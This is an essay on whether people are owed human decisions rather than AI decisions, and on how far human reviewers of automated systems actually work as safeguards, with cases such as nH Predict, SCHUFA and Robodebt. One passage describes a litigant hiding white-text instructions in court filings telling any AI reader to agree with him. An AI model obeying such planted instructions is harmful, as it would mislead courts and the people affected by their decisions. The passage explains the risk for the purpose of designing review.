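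This ground has an advantage over Susienka's because nobody has to find out what the juror felt. It also provides a test for when machines could take over. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez call role-reversibility a "deontic" reason for human judgement, one that concerns what is right rather than what has the best results. It would apply even if machines were better in every utilitarian sense. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and cannot be automated even in principle.

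If mercy meant only a shorter sentence, a machine could provide it by matching a merciful judge's sentences, and the point about mercy would seem to fail the matching test. So the claim that mercy cannot be automated makes most sense if a light sentence counts as mercy only when someone who could have insisted on the full penalty chose to relent. This seems plausible, since few people would call a faulty cash machine generous for paying out too much. Nobody has a right to mercy, so it might seem a poor basis for a right to a human judge. A possible reply is that a defendant can be entitled to a judge capable of mercy without being entitled to receive it, just as a prisoner may have a right to ask for a pardon but no right to get one.

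Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a more basic objection. He thinks role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way, so it may be necessary only for human judges. For example, one reason to make rulers live under their own rules is to deter them from imposing burdens they will never face. An AI judge has no comfort of its own to protect, so it may not need this deterrent.

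If the only purpose of role-reversibility is to prevent abuse, Ebrahimi Afrouzi seems right that the argument from it depends on outcomes. Whether role-reversibility matters for any other reason depends on what self-rule requires. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can say that being judged by one's fellow subjects is part of self-rule and has no substitute. But citizens who voted to have AI judges, and could vote to remove them, would also be governing themselves in a way. It isn't obvious that self-rule requires a fellow citizen to make each decision.

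### Tasioulas's case for a right

The philosopher John Tasioulas also appeals to relations between citizens. His earlier *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* separates the "inherent significance" of using AI from how well it functions, and *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (Tasioulas, 2022) illustrates the difference with two examples. When a patient may have cancer, an accurate diagnosis may be all that matters, and it is largely unimportant whether a person or a machine makes it. But if a robot judge sentences a criminal, something valuable seems to be missing, even if the sentence is less biased than a human judge's would be. Tasioulas thinks part of what is missing is reciprocity among fellow citizens, which he regards as central to the rule of law.

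He also argues that a defendant should receive an explanation he can understand as a reason for imprisoning him, and should have a judge who can be held accountable. An agency could provide at least some of this without a human decision, as the second round of the matching test supposes. But reciprocity and Tasioulas's point that machines have no share in human solidarity survive the test, because a machine would lack reciprocity and solidarity no matter how well it decided or how clearly it explained itself.

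Another of his arguments concerns cases that have no single best answer. A court deciding whether to grant bail considers the risk that the accused will abscond, the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on any dependants, and several decisions might be reasonable. Tasioulas thinks this can be a reason to leave a choice to humans, who express and develop their characters by choosing among reasonable options. The argument is convincing when someone is choosing her own career, but less so when a judge is deciding what happens to somebody else, because the accused gains nothing from the judge's self-expression. Tasioulas weighs this kind of autonomy against the demand to treat like cases alike.

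Such cases also complicate the matching test. If good judges could reasonably disagree about bail, a machine can match only one judge or another, because there is no single decision that a good judge would make. Reasons rule out some options but leave several open, and a person or a machine still has to choose among them. It may then matter more who chooses, although one could also conclude that a consistent machine would at least be fair.

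Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a profile of Tasioulas's work, gives a "right to a human decision" as an example of the new human rights he is developing for an age of AI, though the 2022 essay does not mention it. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, describe it as a qualified right. It could prohibit AI from making certain decisions, or it could allow AI to make them but let people opt out or appeal. For the woman with the back condition, a prohibition would mean that a person had to decide her claim, while with a right to appeal, a person would consider it only if she objected in time.

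Tasioulas's acceptance of a machine's diagnosis is compatible with Susienka's view that doctors, among others, must bear the weight of their decisions. A diagnosis identifies what is wrong with a patient but doesn't settle what to do. Susienka allows that AI might predict how well a treatment will work, but she wants a person to take responsibility for applying that prediction to the particular patient.

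### Huq's case against the right

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines the main justifications for such a right and finds that none supports it in general. Susienka is therefore wrong to name him alongside Tasioulas as an advocate of the right. Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality.

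Huq, a law professor, writes about state decisions to grant or withhold a benefit or to coerce someone. One of his examples is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who missed out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious person looked into the result and found the mistake. A natural conclusion is that everyone in Taylor's position should have a right to have such a person review the result.

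Huq disagrees, mostly because of the effects on the whole system. He thinks machines will often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do, and that human review may add new errors. The people who appeal may be the wealthier or better informed, rather than those the machine misjudged, and officials would struggle to tell honest appeals from dishonest ones. Correcting one case at a time may delay a repair that would help everybody. Huq shares the worry that machine decisions give more power to governments and large companies, but he doubts that individuals could do much about it by exercising a right separately.

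Susienka could accept all of this, since none of it concerns whether a correct decision can still wrong someone. Huq's remarks on dignity challenge Susienka more directly. He points out that going before a human official can be humiliating. A claimant may have to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her quickly and perhaps dislikes her, whereas an impersonal machine does not judge her in that way. He suspects that demanding a person, where a machine could do the job and explain the result, may be little more than an aesthetic preference that our children might not share.

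Huq also answers Susienka's complaint about statistics. She objects that an AI system would judge her by her zip code or her parents' actions, when she deserves a judgement about her own case, and she says that probabilities give no information about any individual case. That last claim is too strong, since a patient learns something useful when a doctor says that a drug works for eight in ten people with the same kind of tumour. Huq notes that machines can use evidence about individuals and that humans often rely on generalisations. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by how individualised they are, how uncertain they are and how much harm they may do, and a machine could in principle do well by that standard.

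Huq accepts a narrower version of the complaint. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has evidence that would have been different if the screen had been red, while someone in another building who knows only that figure does not. Huq thinks this difference matters when the state assigns responsibility for something a person did, but not when it predicts what they will do. By this reasoning, the woman could object to a refusal based only on how rarely people like her qualify. But the remedy would be better evidence about her back, which a machine could examine.

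Huq would still leave a decision to humans where there is no good measure of the thing to be predicted, such as a teacher's contribution to her pupils, or where the decision includes an ethical judgement. Much of what courts do involves ethical judgement, so he and Susienka might want a human judge in the same cases. But Huq's reason is that the tools of 2020 could not do the job, and that reason would no longer apply if later tools could. On Susienka's view, better answers alone would not remove the need for a human judge.

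His argument is probably weakest against claims like hers. He avoids relying on "dignity" and "autonomy" because he finds the terms ambiguous, and tries to show that more specific interests do not justify the right. In a footnote he considers the view that the state's moral legitimacy depends on citizens' personal participation in legal processes. He says he does not find this view compelling, but grants that he cannot fully answer it without a theory of legitimacy, which he does not offer.

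### Testing the argument from respect

Huq's humiliating official is a problem for Susienka's argument. If an official despises claimants, or has stopped noticing them, the woman gets no more recognition from him than from a machine. She may be worse off, because he can insult her with his contempt in a way an automated letter cannot. If that official is the realistic alternative to a machine, it is hard to see what a human decision adds.

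Susienka's best reply is that a duty does not disappear because people neglect it. The official has failed to give the woman something he could have given, and she can reasonably complain about him. Replacing him with a machine would ensure that she never received it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) also hold that decisions about people raise emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automation often relies too much on what is easy to quantify, which changes the nature of the decision. That point is partly about the quality of decisions, so it helps less where the machine decides as well as a good official.

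The reply shows that Susienka's argument requires a conscientious official with enough time, which an agency cannot guarantee just by putting a person in the post. It also raises the question of how much the official has to feel. An official who had to agonise over every refusal could not do the job for long, and claimants would probably not benefit. It seems enough for her to understand what the refusal would do to this particular claimant, take correspondingly more care and stand by the result. Some of Susienka's writing suggests a more emotional requirement, but the modest version is easier to defend as something a claimant can demand.

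A deeper doubt is whether the concern for "dignity" is really a concern about fairness or the ability to contest a decision. The AI systems people know about have often been biased and hard to challenge, so when they imagine a machine without these faults, their suspicion may persist and feel like an insight about respect. Hardly anyone would feel slighted if a machine correctly granted their claim, which also seems to support this doubt. If the value lay in having a person consider the case, a machine's decision should lack that value even when it is favorable.

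One answer is that the value of some other things plainly depends on a person being behind them. Suppose the agency wrongly cut off a man's payments and he died before it restored them. If software wrote and sent his widow a letter of apology without anyone at the agency knowing, the letter would not be an apology, even if it matched word for word what a remorseful director would have written. It is also consistent to want a person behind a refusal but not care who approved an award, because refusing someone an income imposes a burden on her, and burdens call for justification in a way that benefits do not. The example of the letter shows that this kind of value exists, but not that refusing a benefit is more like apologising than like working out a tax bill, and people may continue to disagree about that.

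Huq suggests that the feeling of disrespect is partly a convention that our children may drop. The feeling could still matter now, because on Korsgaard's view final value can depend on circumstances, and these may include what people currently understand as respectful. But if Huq is right, it is harder to present a human decision as a timeless requirement of human dignity.

Some people would rather have a machine decide. A patient might prefer the system that is more likely to find the right treatment, and a defendant from a group that courts have long treated badly might trust a program more than a judge. Insisting on a human decision against their wishes, for the sake of their dignity, would hardly respect them. Susienka agrees that society need not stop people from having AI judges if they want them. This concession is sensible and does little to weaken her argument, because people can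 waive most rights without showing that the rights were worthless. Often the patient would not need to waive anything, because a doctor could rely on the more accurate system and still take responsibility for the treatment. The problem is harder when a public service can afford only one arrangement and its users disagree. Then it matters how much less accurate decisions would be if a human had to make them.

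A final objection is that a future AI might qualify as a moral agent. Susienka doubts it, and she adds that even if an AI could bear moral weight, we might still be wrong to hand our responsibilities to an agent that lacks the obligations people have to one another. This addition seems weaker than the rest of her argument. A newly appointed judge has no relationship with the defendants she will meet, but she acquires duties to them by taking the job. It is unclear why an AI that could understand and accept such duties could not acquire them in the same way. It may be better to accept the objection and conclude that Susienka's premises support a decision by a moral agent, which means a human only as long as no one else qualifies. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would still ask whether the AI could itself be a defendant.

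### Why these arguments do not straightforwardly support oversight

Susienka considers a compromise in which AI decides and human experts can override it. She doubts the experts would override it often, given the psychological and institutional pressure to go along with the system. She quotes Karen Yeung's 2019 study for the Council of Europe, which warns that people in this role can become "moral crumple zones" who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. She also doubts the power to override would be enough even if people were held to account for how they used it, because the arrangement still puts distance between the decision-maker and the person affected.

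That second doubt matters more here, because better training or incentives would not remove it. An overseer can do her job perfectly without considering the woman at all. If the overseer finds no mistake, the refusal goes out, and nobody has asked what it will mean for the woman. The overseer has checked the decision but has not made it, just as a factory inspector checks goods that other people make.

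The official who approves refusals could meet Susienka's requirement by making the decision herself, but she would then be doing more than overseeing. The manager who watches the daily totals could not meet it, even if he was good at spotting faulty updates, and neither could the official who only clicks. A tribunal member who decides an appeal afresh does bear the weight of that decision, but only for claimants who appeal.

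It is less clear which decisions need this treatment. Susienka says that citizens should settle this by public deliberation, and expects them to include decisions about liberty, health and relationships. One of her examples is denying someone cover for life-saving treatment, and refusing a disability claim seems fairly close. The case is again weaker for a claim that can be decided by arithmetic. An agency that accepted the argument might therefore let a machine grant the clear claims, and use the time saved to have officials properly decide the refusals that call for judgement.

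## The view that a required human reviewer is a poor safeguard

An agency that asks officials to decide its difficult refusals expects them to do more than agree with the machine. Several researchers doubt that a legal requirement can make them do so. They object to lawmakers adding a person to a system without finding out whether that person can do the job, because the requirement may then make a bad system look safe. They mostly don't object to people making the decisions.

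### How a reviewer can make a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and finds two flaws in them. He uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement about a specific prediction, so his criticism applies to reviewers, not to every kind of overseer.

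The first problem is that reviewers can't do what the policies ask of them. They often defer to the machine, and when they depart from its advice, they are poor at telling its good outputs from its bad ones. Agencies also tend to introduce an algorithm because it does the task better than their staff, who are then expected to catch its mistakes. An official who is worse than the system overall may still catch some of them, but only with information the system lacks, such as that a claimant's operation failed.

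The second flaw follows from the first. Suppose the benefit system wrongly recommends refusing one valid claim in five. If it sent out the refusals itself, a member of parliament might ask why the agency was using it. If an official has to approve each refusal, the agency can answer that a person checks everything. That answer is true, but it is very misleading if the official catches only a few of the mistakes. Having that answer also gives the agency less reason to repair the system.

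One of Green's examples is the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after seeing a computer-generated score of his risk of reoffending. The company behind the score kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such scores. It reasoned partly that a judge who received written warnings about their limits could always disagree with a score, but it had little evidence that judges could tell when to do so.

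In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to video of a shoplifter. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The criticism had some basis, since detectives had sought confirmation from a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. But blaming the detectives also made it easier for the department to keep using the software.

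Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this kind of reassurance to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They trace the phrase "human in the loop" to control engineering, where a remote operator receives readings from a machine's sensors and sends commands back. A benefit decision has no comparable loop, because the refusal goes to the claimant and need not return to anyone. The phrase therefore does not specify what the official can see, when she can act or whether acting changes anything. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who encounters it to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is of that effect. Their paper is conceptual and does not estimate how often the reassurance is false.

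The second flaw Green identifies also depends on what agencies would do if nobody required a reviewer. Some might drop a controversial system, but others would run it without a reviewer. The Australian government, for example, took compliance officers out of debt recovery and kept Robodebt going for years without a reviewer to make it seem legitimate.

### Who takes the blame

The term "moral crumple zones" in Yeung's warning comes from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that an operator with little control can similarly protect the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame when they fail.

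In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the preliminary accident report, the software failed to identify the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later decided Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

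The driver was partly to blame, since she was looking down just before the crash and may have been streaming a programme. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Aviation researchers had known for decades that people who monitor a machine lose concentration and are bad at taking control at the last second. Google's self-driving project changed direction because its engineers did not think they could solve this problem.

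Elish expects operators to become crumple zones and take the blame mostly after sudden, widely reported accidents in which they seem to have had a chance to step in. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the causes, and the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong. Elish is also writing about public perception, and a court with time and evidence may apportion fault more fairly. Still, an official who approves refusals fits Elish's description fairly well, because the official's name is on the letter and she could in theory have withheld approval.

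An organisation may find this convenient without planning it. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), goes further and describes required oversight as a tool of management. He argues that the law uses a human overseer as a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". Each role suits a different way of organising the work and distributes accountability and liability differently. The official who signs refusals looks like a final decision-maker, and the manager who watches the daily totals looks like a system operator. If both roles satisfy the rules, the agency can choose between them partly by who would answer for mistakes.

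The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive shows how such an incentive can arise. It would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for harm done by AI systems. Laux reports one reading of the draft under which it did not apply where a human overseer stood between the system's output and the damage. Under that reading, a company might have found it cheaper to add a reviewer than to make the system safer. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

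### A person without a defined job

A reviewer who catches nothing gives false comfort. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that adding a person can also create new problems. They describe a mistake they call the MABA-MABA trap, after lists that engineers have drawn up since the 1950s of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker notices that a machine is consistent but misses context, while people understand context but are inconsistent. She adds a person to the machine, expecting the strengths of both. But the combination has weaknesses that neither had alone, including the difficulty of handing control from one to the other.

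The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Elish describes in detail, is a good illustration. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The emergency pumps started automatically, as designed. But the control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and a misleading reading elsewhere led the operators to think there was too much water, so they turned the pumps off. About a third of the uranium core melted. The operators made the accident much worse, but a better-designed control room might have prevented their mistake, so the accident doesn't show that the plant should have had no operators.

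Crootof and colleagues think that regulators often fail to say why a human is required. They identify nine roles, including correcting errors, keeping things going in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility, slowing the process down and simply preserving a human job. These roles need different working conditions. If the benefit official is there to catch errors, she should probably spend her time on the files where the system is least reliable. If she is there for the claimants' dignity, she owes attention to each of them, including those whose cases are easy. If the rule requires only that a human be involved, a manager with a backlog is likely to choose whatever takes the least time.

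They propose regulating the person and the machine together, as governments have done with some success for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They take no position on which decisions people should hand over to machines, and they couldn't easily agree on one. Price expects medical AI to do a great deal of good and thinks doctors will often fail to improve it, while Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make horrific mistakes. They share the same diagnosis despite these different expectations, which counts somewhat in its favour.

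### nH Predict and the 1 per cent target

In the United States, older people can get Medicare, the public health insurance, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. If a plan wants to refuse care as medically unnecessary, federal rules require a physician or another suitably qualified professional to review the refusal first. This rule was already in place when some plans began to use nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre by comparing her with past patients. Its maker, naviHealth, has belonged to the insurer UnitedHealth Group since 2020.

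In March 2023 the journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported on the tool for STAT, a health news outlet. They described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. Her medical notes recorded that she was in severe pain and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. More than a year later, after she had spent her life savings, a federal judge found the decision speculative and ruled that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of care.

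Ross and Herman reported further in November 2023, citing internal documents from naviHealth. The company's target for 2023 was for case managers to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the number of days the algorithm projected, down from an earlier target of 3 per cent. Case managers followed patients' progress and could refer a case to a physician for a decision to end payment. Former employees told the reporters that anyone who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

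One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target left almost no room for judgement if it applied to each patient. If it applied to a case manager's average, she could give one patient an extra day only by taking about a day in total from the others. A physician still made the final decision, but staff working to this target had selected the cases.

UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. It said nH Predict was a guide to the care a patient might need, and that physicians made any decision to refuse coverage using Medicare's criteria. This account is compatible with there being a target, so the dispute is mainly about how far the target determined what staff did.

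On the day the second report appeared, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, broke his leg and ankle at 91. The complaint alleges that the company stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, against his doctors' advice, and that his family then paid for his care until he died about a year later. It also alleges that the tool has an error rate of over 90 per cent, because patients win more than nine in ten appeals. Even if that success rate is right, it does not measure the tool's error rate, because according to the complaint only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, and those who do are likely to have unusually strong cases.

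In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let the families pursue a claim for breach of contract and a closely related one about good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the court could examine whether the company had done what it said. Tunheim did not decide whether UnitedHealth had broken its promise, because at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and considers only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

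In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare, a Medicare Advantage insurer, had refused 10.9 per cent of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The rise coincided with greater automation, which does not prove that automation caused it. The agency that runs Medicare had already told insurers in February 2024 that they could use an algorithm to predict how long a patient would stay, but could not end care based on that prediction alone.

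If the former employees are right, this case differs from the ones Green mainly has in mind. The case managers had clinical training and followed patients, and some apparently saw that the prediction was wrong. They were able to disagree with it, but their employer had made it dangerous to do so. Better training would have done little for Frances Walter if the people who noticed her condition had to meet a target like this one.

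### Looking past the human signature

An insurer or a bank can truthfully say that a person signs off each refusal. The EU's Court of Justice had to decide how much that matters in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-reference company. A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave it a low score. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the bank decided whom to lend to.

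On 7 December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, the bank almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low. The judges were concerned that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA could refuse to explain it on the grounds that the bank made the final decision.

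The Court looked at how much difference the score made, so it did not need to establish what anyone at the bank was thinking, which is far harder. The same reasoning might apply to the benefit agency, whose system in effect scores claims, although the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies.

As with the Durham police, however, the figures from a test based on influence may not show whether reviewers agreed after careful consideration or approved automatically. This may not matter much to someone who values oversight only for its results, but anyone who thinks the claimant is owed a human decision needs to know which happened.

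The judgment did not ban credit scores either. It left the German court to decide whether national law permitted this one. Where an exception applies, the person's main protection is a right to human intervention. A sceptic could fairly point out that this remedies one person's nominal involvement by adding a second person, whose involvement may also be nominal.

### Designing for fallible overseers

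Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. Some decisions would stay entirely with people. If the agency proposes human oversight, it would also have to show evidence that this kind of oversight works, and run experiments if no evidence exists. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

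The benefit agency could test its officials by giving them old files, some with recommendations it knows to be wrong, and seeing how many of the errors they catch in the time they normally have. If they caught one in ten, the agency could no longer present them as a safeguard. Laux likes this approach but warns that it works better for testing safety than fairness, because people agree that deaths and injuries are bad but disagree about what makes a decision fair. A confident written justification can hide that disagreement.

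Officials who must justify a system may also do so dishonestly. The officials behind Robodebt wrote a proposal that misled the Cabinet. Public review would have given outsiders a chance to notice that the department planned to average people's incomes, but only if the department had disclosed the plan.

Laux's answer to this kind of problem is to expect overseers to fail and to build institutions accordingly. He takes the idea from democratic theory, in particular from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy partly because its rules assume that some office-holders will be incompetent or corrupt. Laux proposes six principles for "institutionalising distrust":

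- **Justification.** The institution shows that its overseers are competent, preferably by testing them.
- **Periodical mandates.** Auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing the same client.
- **Collective decisions.** Several people decide together, which makes one person's bias or dishonesty less damaging.
- **Limited competence of institutions.** No oversight body holds all the power, and others can check it. ("Competence" here means legal authority rather than skill.)
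- **Justiciability and accountability.** The people affected can complain, appeal or sue.
- **Transparency.** The public can find out how the oversight works, how well it performs and whether the human involvement is real.

The principles can conflict, since an auditor who moves on every two years has less time to learn how a system works. Their effect also depends on details such as group size. The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match may guard against one of them having bad motives, but Laux thinks two people are too few to gain much from pooling their judgements and that this would require a third. He also thinks the principles correct bad incentives more reliably than they make up for a lack of skill.

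That makes them a fairly good fit for a case like nH Predict. Adding more case managers would not have helped if they all had the same target. But if naviHealth had been required to publish the target, regulators and families could have challenged it in its first month instead of waiting for a leak.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that regulators focus too much on one person facing one machine. Professionals acquire and keep their expertise by working with others, so how well they oversee an AI system depends on their relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people their decisions affect. An official who is unsure about a claim might once have asked a colleague. If she now sees a precise-looking score, she may not ask, and over the years she may become worse at noticing what the score leaves out. Banks also wants officials and developers to work together,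 since officials see unusual cases that developers never hear about and developers can change the system.

This argument is plausible, and it explains something a checklist for individual reviewers would miss. But the essay is short and theoretical, and it doesn't show that agencies with better working relationships catch more errors. Close relationships can also make people less willing to object, which is why Laux wants auditors to rotate.

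### What the criticism leaves standing

The criticism is strongest against a law that requires a reviewer and nothing more. Such a law can leave claimants worse off than no law if it persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. The criticism is weaker against oversight in general, because the critics' own remedies rely on it. Under Green's scheme, officials must still decide whether to use a system, and the public must be able to stop them. Laux says that his principles are not an argument for getting rid of human control. The critics would give up the assumption that a person at the end of the process makes it safe, but an agency that can show its reviewers catch errors could keep them.

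The critics mostly leave open whether people are owed a human decision for its own sake. The first flaw Green identifies is about competence, but a judge can give a defendant her full attention and take responsibility for the sentence even if she is worse than a machine at predicting who will reoffend. If Susienka is right about what the defendant is owed, he has received it. A claimant has not received it when an official approves a refusal without thinking, but that is a reason to complain about the agency and doesn't show that she was owed nothing. The moral crumple zone also fails to provide what Susienka asks for, which is someone to bear the moral weight of a decision, because the official there takes the blame for a decision she hardly made.

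Still, people who believe in a right to a human decision have reason to worry. If seeing a machine's recommendation makes it very hard for officials to reach their own view, then to protect that right the agency may have to hide the recommendation until they have reached one, or stop using the machine in those cases. Either would cost more than having officials approve what the machine suggests.

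A right to a human decision could also become as hollow as the rules that Green criticises. An agency could count every click as a decision, and a claimant would have no way of knowing whether an official had really made one. The law could require that officials have enough time, see the whole file and face no penalty for disagreeing with the system. Inspectors could check these requirements, which would have protected Frances Walter better than a physician's signature did. They would give an official the opportunity to make her own decision, but she might still not take it.

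## How human sense-checks work within quality assurance

An agency that relies on people to check a machine has to find out whether the checking works. Factories and statistical offices faced the same problem long before AI and developed quality assurance to deal with it.

Suppose the benefit agency also uses its AI system to write a one-page summary of every claimant's file. An official reads the summary, looks at as much of the file as she has time for, and decides the claim. A mistake in the summary can cause a claimant to lose their income, even though the summary doesn't recommend a decision.

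### Assurance, control and sense-checks

Quality assurance consists of planned activities that give good reason to believe a process produces outputs fit for purpose. For the summaries, it would include deciding what a good summary contains, testing the system, training reviewers and measuring how many faults they miss. Quality control is the narrower task of examining the outputs and correcting or rejecting those that fall short, as when a reviewer reads a summary and sends it back. If an agency pays people to read summaries but never checks how many faults they catch, it is doing very little quality assurance, even though the reading counts as quality control.

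The British government's main guidance on the subject is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), written by government analysts for anyone who commissions, produces or checks analysis. It separates verification, which tests whether work meets its specification, from validation, which tests whether it meets its users' needs. Suppose the specification requires a summary to list every diagnosis and fit on one page. A reviewer can verify that by comparing the summary with the medical records. But if the decision depends on how far the claimant can walk on a bad day, and the specification omits this, a summary can pass verification and still be of little use. The agency would discover this by asking officials and claimants what they need the summary to contain.

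In a sense-check, a person judges, without redoing the work, whether an output is plausible and fit for use. *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI*, Digital.govt.nz's guidance for New Zealand's public servants, gives an example in which someone uses AI to shorten a long public document for a website and asks a colleague to review the result as a quality check. It also tells the author to make sure, before publishing, that everything is accurate and no key context is missing. That takes more than a sense-check, because finding what is missing from a summary requires going back to the original document.

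The AQuA Book's closest equivalent to a sense-check is "informal analysis", a family of verification techniques that rely on human reasoning and subjectivity. A sense-check can also contribute to validation. For example, an experienced official may see at once that a summary would not help her decide a claim, even if she cannot say which rule it breaks.

### What a sense-check finds and misses

Sense-checks are good at finding things that can't be right. A reviewer who knows the work will probably question a weekly income of £40,000, or an operation dated before the patient was born. She may also notice a contradiction, such as a claimant who cannot stand unaided in the first paragraph but walks to work in the third. These checks are quick because she needs only the summary and her general knowledge, and she can catch oddities that nobody thought to write a rule about.

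A false statement that sounds plausible is much harder to catch. If the doctor's letter says the woman with the back condition can walk 20 metres and the summary says 200, both figures are believable. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a summary that leaves out her failed operation may contain nothing that looks wrong.

Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes court cases that show how far a convincing document can mislead. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, AI-generated court transcripts appeared to carry a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had neither transcribed nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted her. Reading the false transcripts more closely would probably not have revealed the forgery. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a man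 representing himself hid tiny white text in his court filings, mostly instructions telling any AI system that read them to agree with him. The trick had no effect because the court was not using AI to decide the filing. But if an AI system did summarise such a file, a reviewer could read the same pages and never see the text that had influenced the summary.

Some faults appear only across many summaries. Suppose the system tends to write that men have "severe pain" and that women "report discomfort", when their medical notes are alike. Each summary might be defensible, and a reviewer who saw 20 a day would have trouble noticing the pattern. The agency could look for it by running pairs of files through the system that are identical except for the claimant's sex, or by comparing thousands of summaries with the notes behind them. Reviewers can still help interpret any difference it finds.

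### Who checks whom

The government published the first AQuA Book in 2015, after Sir Nicholas Macpherson reviewed how departments assured the quality of their models. The 2025 revision adds guidance on AI. Most of the book concerns forecasts, cost models and similar analysis, so the benefit agency would have to adapt it, but the roles it defines carry over fairly easily.

Quality assurance involves four roles. The commissioner asks for the work and accepts it as fit for purpose. The analyst designs the work, does it and tests it. The assurer reviews that testing, does further checks if they seem necessary and reports errors to the analyst. The approver scrutinises what the analyst and assurer have done and confirms that the work has been properly assured. At the agency, the commissioner might be the head of disability benefits, the analyst the team that sets up the system, the assurer someone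 from another team, and the approver a director. The AI system fills none of these roles, so if it invents a diagnosis, the people who set it up and accepted it still have to explain why it was in use.

In a small project one person may take several roles, but the Government Analysis Function forbids anyone to be both analyst and assurer. This rule is mandatory, but departments may deviate from many of the Function's other rules if they explain why. A team that has spent a year on a system tends to test for the problems it has already thought of.

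The reviewers who read summaries every day are part of the routine operation, so somebody independent also needs to check their work. *Government functional standard GovS 010* (2025), which sets out what the government expects of analysis across its departments, recommends at least three levels of assurance: testing by or for the managers who run the work, review by skilled people independent of them, and, where appropriate, audits by independent bodies. The agency's reviewers would belong to the first level. A second team could recheck some of the summaries that the reviewers had passed, and auditors could examine the whole arrangement. HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, has a small team that does something similar to the second team's work for its own analysis. Extra levels help only if they look at different evidence, because teams that all read the same log would miss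 the same faults.

The amount of checking should be proportionate to the risk, which in the AQuA Book combines the likelihood of an error with the harm it would do. The agency should also consider how complex and new the method is, how much it affects the public and how heavily the decision depends on it. Fairly light checking may be enough if officials read the whole file and use the summary only to navigate it, but if they have four minutes per claim and read only the summary, the agency needs much stronger evidence that the summaries are sound.

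The Government Analysis Function advises against tolerating high risks. If further checks can't reduce a high risk, the agency has to consider stopping the work or transferring the risk. If it must carry on, the commissioner should fully understand the risk. The guidance assumes that analysts can usually make errors less likely but cannot change how much harm those errors would do. Here the agency could also limit the harm by letting officials use the summaries to grant claims but requiring them to read the full file before refusing one.

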